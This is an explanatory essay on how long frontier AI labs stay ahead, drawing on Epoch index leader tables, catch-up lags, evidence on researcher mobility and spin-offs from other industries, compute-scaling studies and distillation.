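# Researcher departures, spin-off labs and the length of frontier AI leads

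## What a frontier lead is and what researchers know that rivals do not

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or close to the highest capability available. Its lead is how far ahead of the next lab it is, usually measured in months. One common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. In Epoch's data up to September 2026, every model to top the index since March 2023 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies are some months behind.

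No company has led frontier AI for long. Researchers move between AI labs or leave to start new ones (spin-off labs), taking what they know with them. Whether these moves keep leads short depends on what knowledge a researcher can take and on what "months ahead" measures.

### Compute, data and insights

The three inputs to a model are compute, data and algorithmic insight. Compute is the computing power that a lab uses to train models, run them and do experiments. Data is the text, code, images and practice tasks that the model learns from. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that improves models or makes them cheaper to train or run. Examples include a good recipe for mixing training data and the training method behind "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer.

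The inputs partly substitute for one another. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, though it labels that figure speculative. It puts Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, at 5.8 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with less than a tenth of the training compute. Better insight probably accounts for some of that, and better data may too, including data from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The two estimates don't show how much each contributed.

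Training produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. A model with a trillion weights, at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals the file can run the model that day, given enough chips. But the file doesn't show how the lab chose the data, which experiments failed, or what the lab plans to try next. The stolen model also stays only as capable as it was when it was taken, while frontier labs go on to train better ones.

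A lab's insights are spread across its training code, internal documents, experiment logs and unrecorded conversations between colleagues. Some are tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down, such as a sense of when a training run is going wrong. Negative results are also useful, because an engineer who knows that four approaches failed can save a new employer the compute needed to try them. A researcher who leaves without any files still takes what they know. How useful that is elsewhere depends on whether the insight can be explained in a sentence or takes months of practice to learn.

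A researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge to the new employer, but the old employer keeps its data centres and, barring theft, its model weights. Departures can therefore directly reduce only the part of a lead that comes from knowing something rivals don't.

### Seventeen new leaders, nine changes of lab

The ECI draws on more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch anchors the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It then orders models by release date and counts how many days each one holds the highest score.

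By that count, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, released Claude 3 Opus. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI gives a median of about seven weeks for the 17 models that led after GPT-4, through June 2026.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as a lead that had "changed hands 17 times". That is true of models and wrong for companies. The September list of leaders from Epoch AI also has 17 successors to GPT-4, and only nine of them came from a different lab than the model they displaced. In the other eight cases OpenAI overtook itself. Grouping the list by company gives a different picture of the frontier:

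| Lab on top | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 |
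| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 9 Jun 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | still on top on 1 Sep 2026 | 84 or more |

Between the end of GPT-4's run and June 2026, OpenAI was on top for 668 of 831 days, or about 80% of the time. Its three longest spells in that period each lasted six to seven months. The seven-week median largely reflects how often labs release models, so quoting it as the length of a company's lead makes the race look closer than it was.

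Some of the lead changes in the table are very small, because Epoch counts a new leader whenever a model's central estimate exceeds the previous best. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, when the uncertainty on each score was several points wide. Epoch also refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can reorder models with close scores. The last row of the table depends on one such reordering. GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0 in Epoch's earlier data, but by September Claude Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7.

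Which model leads can also depend on the subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Later versions of both models were the top two on the ECI when Hong (2026) tested them on Epoch's own office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

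### Time at the top, time to match, and the internal gap

People use "lead" for at least three quantities, and GPT-5 shows how far apart they can be.

It held the top position for 61 days, until its own developer, OpenAI, released GPT-5 Pro on 7 October 2025. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points higher.

The time rivals needed to match GPT-5's score of 150 was much longer, and it varied a lot by rival:

| Company | First model above GPT-5's score | Days after GPT-5 |
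|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | 103 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 182 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, Feb 2026 | 194 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1, Apr 2026 | 243 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, Apr 2026 | 244 |

(Anthropic's figure is harsh. Claude Opus 4.5 had come within 0.03 points in November, which is a tie for any practical purpose and would make it 109 days.)

A lead can also mean the gap between the best models inside each lab, released or not. An index of public models doesn't measure this gap and can even rank the wrong lab first. The clearest example in the data is OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI lists as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro topped the ECI for the 16 days before that release, although OpenAI had announced a stronger model more than three months earlier. The version of o3 that OpenAI released may have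 differed from the one it announced.

The internal gap matters most to the question of departures, but it also has the worst data. A researcher who leaves a lab knows about its unreleased models. If that knowledge helps the new employer, it shortens a lead that no public ranking has recorded yet.

### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so the lag between the best open-weight models and the frontier is a rough guide to how long a capability stays exclusive to labs that keep their weights private. Epoch AI measured this lag for each day from January to late May 2026 by finding the most recent date on which the frontier was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, up from three in an earlier study of 2023 to 2025.

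The "not clearly better" test is generous, since the open model passes if it wins in just 5% of resampled scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher central score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month estimate than to the headline one.

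Chinese models have lagged the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch's data stop around December 2025, but the same method works on newer scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3, a level the US frontier had passed on 5 March. That lag of 133 days, or 4.4 months, is near the short end of the range.

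These lags are measured backward from the follower's release, which makes them shorter than the matching times in the table above. GLM-5.1 arrived 243 days after GPT-5, but by Epoch's method it was only 140 days behind, because the frontier had stayed near GPT-5's level until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November. A short lag can also coincide with a large gap in capability. On a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60.

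The followers do worse on narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a visual reasoning test built around IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that in August the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months. Kimi K3 is close to the frontier on the general index, but it scored 32.2% in a UK–US study of cyberattack ability in which the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

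Epoch itself gives two reasons why the general index may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and the leading closed labs sometimes hold back their best models. Four months is therefore probably an underestimate of the gap.

### Why the length matters

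Leads matter partly because some people fear, and others hope, that one will become a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term. No lead so far looks like one. OpenAI's year alone at the top with GPT-4 brought it customers and fame and left its rivals free to catch up. But a lead of the same length puts its holder further ahead when progress is faster. The frontier rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and now rises by 14, so a year's lead then was less than half as large as it would be now.

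The other reason is safety, because a lab that is well ahead can stop to test or fix a model and still be ahead afterwards. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company has several times given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He also concedes that being in front speeds up the field, even though it makes it easier to pull other labs toward good practice.

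The November 2026 essay proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. During the wait, a lab could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from building their successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic has committed on its own to a 14-day version as an experiment. The mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this offer hopelessly small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

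A 60-day wait is long for one lab acting alone, compared with the measured leads. The median model since GPT-4 lost the top place after about 49 days, so a typical leader would have been overtaken before its own lab could use it for research. Google took 103 days to pass GPT-5, so a 90-day wait would have left less than two weeks of that lead. The lab would lose less than these figures suggest, because its research would continue with the previous model during the wait. Even so, the shortness of these leads helps explain why Amodei wants a law that binds every US lab at once. The labs would then stay in roughly the same order, and the lead at stake would be the one over China.

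A single wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than that lead, but repeated waits would use up more of it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total, slightly less than Kimi K3's lag of 133 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports similar estimates from the AI Futures Project itself: a delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. All of these estimates are very uncertain, and the comparison assumes that Chinese labs would not slow down when American ones did.

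People who accept roughly these numbers still disagree about how much caution the lead allows. Amodei thinks the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No lead in Epoch's data is nearly that long, so he wants the United States to seek an agreement with China instead of relying on its lead.

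## The view that departing researchers keep leads short

One explanation for these short leads is that the researchers who create them keep leaving. When a lab finds a better way to train models, some of the researchers who learn it soon move to a competitor. On this view, a lab stays ahead only until its latest insights reach another lab. A new discovery gives it a new lead but doesn't slow the spread of insights.

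The best-known version of this view is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He said people gossiped about their work at San Francisco parties, and a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million to switch sides. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and he thought those secrets could easily be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute.

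Aschenbrenner's now-dated account describes the labs of mid-2024 as a recent insider saw them. He worried more about Chinese spies than about ordinary job changes. He also predicted that the gaps between labs would widen because the leaders had stopped publishing, unless their secrets leaked. No lab has pulled years ahead since. Leaks could explain this, but so could the secrets being worth less than he thought.

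Hiring one person, losing a whole team and talking with a friend at another lab spread different kinds of knowledge at different speeds. Older industries offer evidence on each.

### A rival hires one person

On their first day, a new hire can pass on facts such as which experiments failed at their previous lab. Staff at quantitative trading firms told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's edge. Yet those firms keep their secrets, so information that takes only an hour to share may not leak for years.

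Skills move more slowly, and patents give a rough measure of that movement. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) matched each patent held by inventors who later changed employer with a similar patent from the same year, then compared how often the hiring firm cited each group before and after the move. The firm's citations of the recruit's earlier patents rose by 202% relative to the matched patents. The starting point was tiny, so this increase amounts to one extra citation a year for every 39 patents.

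Patents are public, and the hiring firm could have read these ones at any time. The jump after the move therefore suggests that the inventor brought something that the document lacked, which is good evidence for the role of tacit knowledge. But almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own old ideas. Leaving out the recruit's collaborators as well, everyone else at the firm accounted for only a third of it. The recruit's share also stayed high over time, when one might expect it to shrink as colleagues learned. A lab that hires one expert may mostly get one expert's work, and another lab can hire that expert away again. (Singh and Agrawal concede that firms may recruit in fields they already meant to enter, which would inflate the effect.)

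Some employers learn more from a recruit than others do. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with them when the new employer was less bound to its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from the employer's, and when the engineer worked outside the employer's core areas. Hiring a researcher from one frontier lab to do the same job at another meets few of these conditions. A hire by a newcomer or a company changing course meets more of them, which would make hiring more useful for catching up than for overtaking. However, the study tracked knowledge through patent citations, which can't capture a warning about a failed experiment, and a close competitor could use that warning immediately.

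Rivals also choose whom to approach. *Markets for Inventors*, which studies IBM inventors, lists the quality of an inventor's work among the predictors of who leaves. A count of departures can therefore understate what a lab loses.

### A team leaves to start a company

A team takes more with it than a single recruit can, because its members already know how to work together and between them cover most of the job. The standard example is Fairchild Semiconductor, which eight employees of the Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory left to found in 1957. Within five months, according to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, they had equipped a laboratory, developed new processes and equipment, and brought out a line of transistors.

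Fairchild then lost its own people in the same way. In 1967 investors restarted a struggling chip company, National Semiconductor, by hiring Fairchild's general manager, Charles Sporck, and a team of his colleagues. A year later Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left to found Intel. By 1986 an industry family tree showed 126 semiconductor companies that traced directly to Fairchild.

The family tree is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows where founders used to work but little about what they took with them. Many of the spin-offs also failed because of weak products, bad timing or poor management. Fairchild would have lost some of its lead even if everybody had stayed, because it licensed its most important invention, the planar process for making chips with a flat, protected surface, to other large manufacturers.

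The car industry offers better evidence that the founders' experience mattered. Klepper (2007), in *Silicon Valley Chip off the Old Detroit Bloc*, argues that among Detroit's car makers only the spin-offs did unusually well. If just being in Detroit had been the advantage, the other local firms should have done well too. He makes a similar case for the chip industry, using market shares and company sales up to 2002.

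Spin-offs also prompt people who had no part in founding them to leave their jobs. In the 1970s annual staff turnover at Silicon Valley electronics firms averaged more than 35% and reached 59% at small ones, according to figures from the scholar AnnaLee Saxenian that Singh and Agrawal quote. The usual explanation, which the legal scholar Ronald Gilson made famous, is that California does not enforce non-compete clauses, contract terms that bar a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. The economists Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer linked this policy to more job changes in California's computer industry. Singh and Agrawal also cite a study of Michigan's non-compete law by Marx, Strumsky and Fleming as support for Saxenian's account.

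*Spinoffs and the Mobility of U.S. Merchant Semiconductor Inventors* puts more weight on the new companies. Most of the extra movement in Silicon Valley came from inventors leaving established firms for recent entrants, and spin-offs raised mobility even without California's ban on noncompete agreements or Silicon Valley's cluster of firms. If that holds for AI, a spin-off makes further departures more likely, regardless of what employment contracts allow.

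A company can also learn from the firms that hire its former employees. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports that chip firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them, apparently because former colleagues stay in touch. A leading lab has less to learn from a follower than the follower has to learn from it, so this exchange should still shorten the lead, but by less than if knowledge flowed only to the follower.

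### Friends at different labs talk

Know-how can spread between firms without anyone resigning. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, small plants that melt scrap. He picked the four largest producers and six others at random, then added one that people in the industry had described as unusually secretive. The secretive firm refused to trade know-how with other firms, but the first ten all did, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free.

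The engineers were not careless. They helped people who could return the favour, and they held back whatever seemed vital to their own firm. Von Hippel explains this with a small model. Two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece is worth R to a firm when both have it, plus an extra ΔR to a firm that has it alone. One round of trading then pays a firm as follows:

| | The other firm shares | The other firm keeps quiet |
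|---|---|---|
| **It shares** | 2R | R |
| **It keeps quiet** | 2R + ΔR | R + ΔR |

In a single round, a firm always gains ΔR more by keeping quiet than by sharing. Over many rounds, two firms that share each get 2R per round, while two that keep quiet each get R + ΔR, so sharing is better when R is larger than ΔR. Most engineering know-how meets this condition because a competent rival could work it out anyway. The balance can also change from month to month. Aerospace engineers said they swapped know-how freely until a big government contract came up, stopped while their firms were competing for it, and started again after the award.

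In AI, a fix for a crash-prone training cluster probably passes the test, while the method behind the first reasoning models would have failed it badly. Informal talk between researchers should therefore spread the many small fixes that keep training runs going, but few of the insights that make up a lead.

However, secrets stay inside a firm only as long as everyone there judges correctly what to withhold. One minimill kept a rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, at a time when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make. Then its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department. An engineer's interests can also differ from the firm's, since helping people at other firms is a good way to find the next job.

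Pedraza-Fariña (2017), in *Spill Your (Trade) Secrets*, draws on economic sociology to make a stronger argument, that new ideas come from these informal networks in complex fields where knowledge is advancing quickly and is spread across many firms. A lab that cut its staff off from the networks would protect its existing secrets but produce fewer new ideas.

### How fast secrets reached rivals

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to estimate how quickly information reaches rivals. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and they knew the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. These averages cover information that spread by any route, so departures explain only part of the speed.

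A leak that takes a year is slow by the standards of frontier AI. A rival that needed a year to learn how GPT-5 worked would have found out in August 2026, nine months after Google passed it. But the leak may begin well before release. If a lab settles on a technique nine months before the model comes out, a rival that learns of it a year later will have it three months after release, which is about when Google passed GPT-5.

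A rival still needs time and money to use what it has learned. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reports on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Imitators needed on average about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its cost. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that outsiders couldn't get.

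Citations suggest an even longer delay. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* puts the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Those figures measure the time until borrowed knowledge appears in a firm's own published work, which can be long after the firm first heard of it.

So the speed at which secrets leaked in older industries can't explain AI leads of three to six months. Either AI secrets leak several times faster, or rivals get most of what they need some other way. Faster leaks are plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same city, many of their insights are short enough to explain over dinner, and a lab can test a new training trick without building a factory. But none of the evidence from steel, chips or chemicals shows how much faster secrets would leak in AI.

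### AI staff moves between ordinary companies

Two recent studies look at AI workers directly, using career histories that the data company Revelio Labs collects from online profiles.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and identified 1.2 million AI workers by keywords in their job titles and descriptions. For each of 3,502 listed American companies, they calculated how AI-intensive its recruits' previous employers were. Companies that hired from more AI-intensive employers sold slightly more, given the same staff, capital and materials. The estimated effect is about 0.5%, which means that doubling the AI intensity of the previous employers goes with roughly 0.35% more sales.

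Wang and colleagues describe this as two to three times the effect of hiring ordinary IT staff. That holds only relative to the number of workers, since AI staff were about 0.2% of the workforce and IT staff about 2%. In absolute terms the AI effect is smaller, at 0.5% against 2% to 3%. Better companies may also attract better-placed recruits. To account for this, the study used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect hiring but should not otherwise affect a company's sales. The results pointed in the same direction, though Wang and colleagues declined to interpret their size.

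The study's most striking claim is that the gains come from recruits whose old employers were "flat", with few layers of management, or ran many quick experiments. Frontier labs seem to fit that description well. But the study measures flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, with levels capped at 12. A company with 120,000 staff and 12 levels scores 10,000, so it counts as flatter than a 60-person start-up with three levels, which scores 20. The result may partly show that recruits from very large companies are valuable.

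In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million records to map workers' moves among listed firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They scored each firm by how many AI workers it attracted and how central those workers' previous employers were, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, 72.6% of core firms were still in the core a year later, compared with 90.5% in the equivalent network for other staff. If firms dropped out at random at those rates, half of the AI core would be gone in just over two years, and half of the other core in about seven.

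One would expect that sort of churn if no employer could hold on to its advantage in people. But hiring also became more concentrated, with the top tenth of recipients taking 73% of AI recruits in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. A one-standard-deviation improvement in a company's position in the network was associated with a company value about 2.3% higher the following year. The link with earnings was weaker. Li and colleagues note that good prospects may attract both talented staff and investors, in which case the recruits' knowledge need not explain either link.

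Neither study is very relevant to frontier AI. Li and colleagues include only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and their American top ten for 2022 includes Walmart and General Motors. Wang and colleagues count private firms as previous employers, but they measure the benefit in a listed company's sales, where a recruit who saved Google two months of research would barely show up.

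### Why a bigger lab might leak more

Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' secrets, but he thought only "dozens" needed the details of any one breakthrough. When more people know an insight, the first of them is likely to leave with it much sooner. Suppose that 5% of the people who know it move to a rival each year. If 40 people know it, two leave each year, and the first leaves after about six months on average. If 2,000 know it, a hundred leave each year, and the average wait for the first is under four days. The 5% is made up, but at any fixed rate, doubling the number of insiders halves the average wait, provided that they decide independently.

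A large project may also give its staff more reasons to leave. It has few senior posts for the number of people who could fill them, each person gets less of the credit, and more people disagree with any decision about direction. This is plausible, but in Saxenian's turnover figures, small firms lost a larger share of their staff. The stronger argument is that a large firm can lose more people in total even at a lower rate. A firm of 1,000 that loses 35% of its staff in a year loses 350 people, while a firm of 100 that loses 59% loses 59.

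However, people in large organisations usually know a smaller share of the work. Someone who leaves a team of 40 may be able to rebuild the entire method, while someone who leaves a lab of 2,000 may know only how it filters its data. As a lab grows, then, its first leak comes sooner, but the full method may not leak any sooner unless a manager who oversees several parts leaves or a group leaves together. A larger lab should also discover more, so its lead shrinks only if the extra staff add more to the leaks than to the research.

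### The chip comparison at AI prices

Intel started with about $3 million, or roughly $30 million in today's money. Noyce and Moore put in $245,000 each, and the investor Arthur Rock added $10,000 and raised another $2.5 million, according to Chip History's *Intel's 35th Anniversary History Booklet*. Li and colleagues note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026 alone. Not all of that is for training models, but the gap is so large that excluding the rest would hardly change the comparison.

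Davis (2001), in *Learning Silicon Valley Way*, treats a large technological opportunity as central to Silicon Valley's take-off, and AI offers one too. But a departing AI team can know as much as Fairchild's founders did and still need billions of dollars from outside before it can compete at the frontier, so a family tree of 126 frontier labs is very unlikely. Fairchild had a product on the market in five months, while Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, took about three years to top the Epoch index.

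High research costs, however, make individual hires more valuable. If Mansfield's average applied to a $1 billion research programme, an imitator would spend $650 million and save $350 million. Someone who can deliver even part of that saving is worth a very high salary. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025. Even $500 million is less than 0.3% of Alphabet's planned spending for 2026.

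Costs also limit where departing researchers can use their knowledge. Intel's founders could use theirs in a leased building in Mountain View, while someone who leaves a frontier lab can use most of theirs only at the few companies with enough compute. The leader therefore faces few small imitators, but one well-equipped rival is enough to end its lead.

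## The view that computing power and public channels set the lead

Another explanation for short leads gives departing researchers almost no role. On this view, a model's capability depends mostly on compute, and several companies can afford similar amounts of it. A follower can get most of the knowledge it needs without hiring anyone, by reading papers, downloading open-weight models, training on the leader's outputs or redoing the research. This view implies that leads would still have lasted only months if no researcher had left their lab since 2023.

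### Compute and test scores across 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, supply the main statistical evidence for this view. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the training compute of each and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted one equation to all of them:

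log-odds of score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are ln(score / (1 − score)), after a correction for lucky guesses. The period effect is what developers in general gained over time without using more compute. The developer effect, the measure of "secret sauce", is the advantage of one company's models over those of small developers at the same compute and date. The remainder is specific to a single model.

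The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times the compute roughly doubles the odds of a right answer. Any other effect of 0.79 is therefore equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. By this measure, general progress between the first period (up to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024) was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across the full sample. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14% to 18% to developer effects, though this share reaches 34% when they split the big developers' models by size. Almost half of the variation in the full sample is unexplained.

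Compute matters much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues took the top-scoring models from the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each score into the parts of the equation. Compute made up 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's, hence their headline figure of 80% to 90%. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the two models, which alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. General progress added 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3.

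Among smaller models, by contrast, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. Distillation explains part of this. The smallest model to reach that score, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, was cut down from a larger Nvidia model and trained to imitate it, and the compute figure covers only the small model's own training.

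Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

### What the 80 to 90% figure covers

The figure comes from two models released more than a year apart, so it doesn't measure the share of the gap between, say, OpenAI and Google that is due to compute. A lead is a gap between labs at one moment, and growth in every lab's compute is little evidence of which one is ahead.

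The developer effects are closer to what one would want to know. Converted at the study's exchange rate, they look like this for some of the main companies:

| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Efficiency relative to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61× |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13× |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10× |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9× |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6× |
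| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2× |

The efficiency estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within a factor of two of one another, which fits the compute view, but they are very uncertain. One standard error either side of OpenAI's estimate runs from 1.4× to 79×, so OpenAI could be hardly more efficient than a small developer, or it could be the most efficient company in the table.

The two frontier models are also odd endpoints. Llama 2 70B was the best model of its period only in this dataset. GPT-4 had been out since March 2023 and had used about 26 times as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Compute still grew about 190-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but the GPT-4.5 figure is an outside guess of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's later Grok 4. If that guess is too high, it would also explain why GPT-4.5 looks so inefficient in the decomposition.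 Mertens and colleagues found that compute was still the main driver when they excluded models whose compute figures came from this source, but this removed the large closed models for which the question matters most.

The study has other limits. It relies on a single test, MMLU-Pro, although a check on competition mathematics gave similar results, attributing about three-quarters of frontier performance to compute. The data end in March 2025, and the study leaves out reasoning models, including o1, because it had no figures for the compute they use while answering. Adding ten of them back lowered the estimate of how much frontier progress depends on scale.

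Later models suggest that compute is a poor guide to how frontier models rank against each other. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute to train as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 2.6 points higher on the ECI. Five months after Grok 4's release, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of its score with less than 1% of the compute. The regression is good evidence that a lab needs an enormous amount of compute to lead, but weak evidence about why some of the few labs with that much compute do better than others.

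### Ways to catch up without hiring anyone

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute might compete. Many Chinese and open-weight developers are in roughly that position. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

The oldest channel is publication. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The leading labs now keep more of their research private, but others still publish. DeepSeek has described a way to shrink the working memory that a model needs (multi-head latent attention, or MLA) and a cheaper method of training by trial and error, which grades a batch of answers against one another (group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO). Epoch judges whether a channel closes a gap by whether it helps the follower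 more than the leader. Publication largely fails this test because the richest labs can read the papers too.

Open-weight models give others more than papers do, because anyone can inspect the design, run the model and continue its training. In return, the developer gets help meeting demand. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their machines. Open weights are likely to remain a public channel as long as some developer finds this trade attractive.

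A rival can also learn a lot from hearing that something works. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after one person had done it. DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but it did not publish the full method for more than seven months. By then, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold from the broad outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90, with perhaps half the training compute. The team had to do its own research, but it knew which direction to take and that the approach would probably work.

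Something similar happened with reasoning models. OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024, and several other labs had their own within months. Epoch repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. If that is true, Anthropic may have rediscovered the idea because it was already close, or somebody may have told them, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Distillation

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next word. This saves a lot of compute. The small models in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) were competitive with models of similar size that had used up to ten times as much. That comparison leaves out the teacher, which took 18 times as much compute to train as the largest student. Distillation is attractive to a rival who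 uses somebody else's model as the teacher because the rival doesn't have to train it.

A rival usually can't see a closed model's full probabilities, though. Instead, it sends the model many questions and trains on the text it returns, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says is better described as synthetic data. The text is more useful if it includes the model's reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a model with three billion weights scored 3% on school-level maths problems after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the worked reasoning of commercial models. On a harder set, the reasoning helped little, with scores of 11% from answers alone and 12% to 16% from reasoning. The model may have been too small to learn more.

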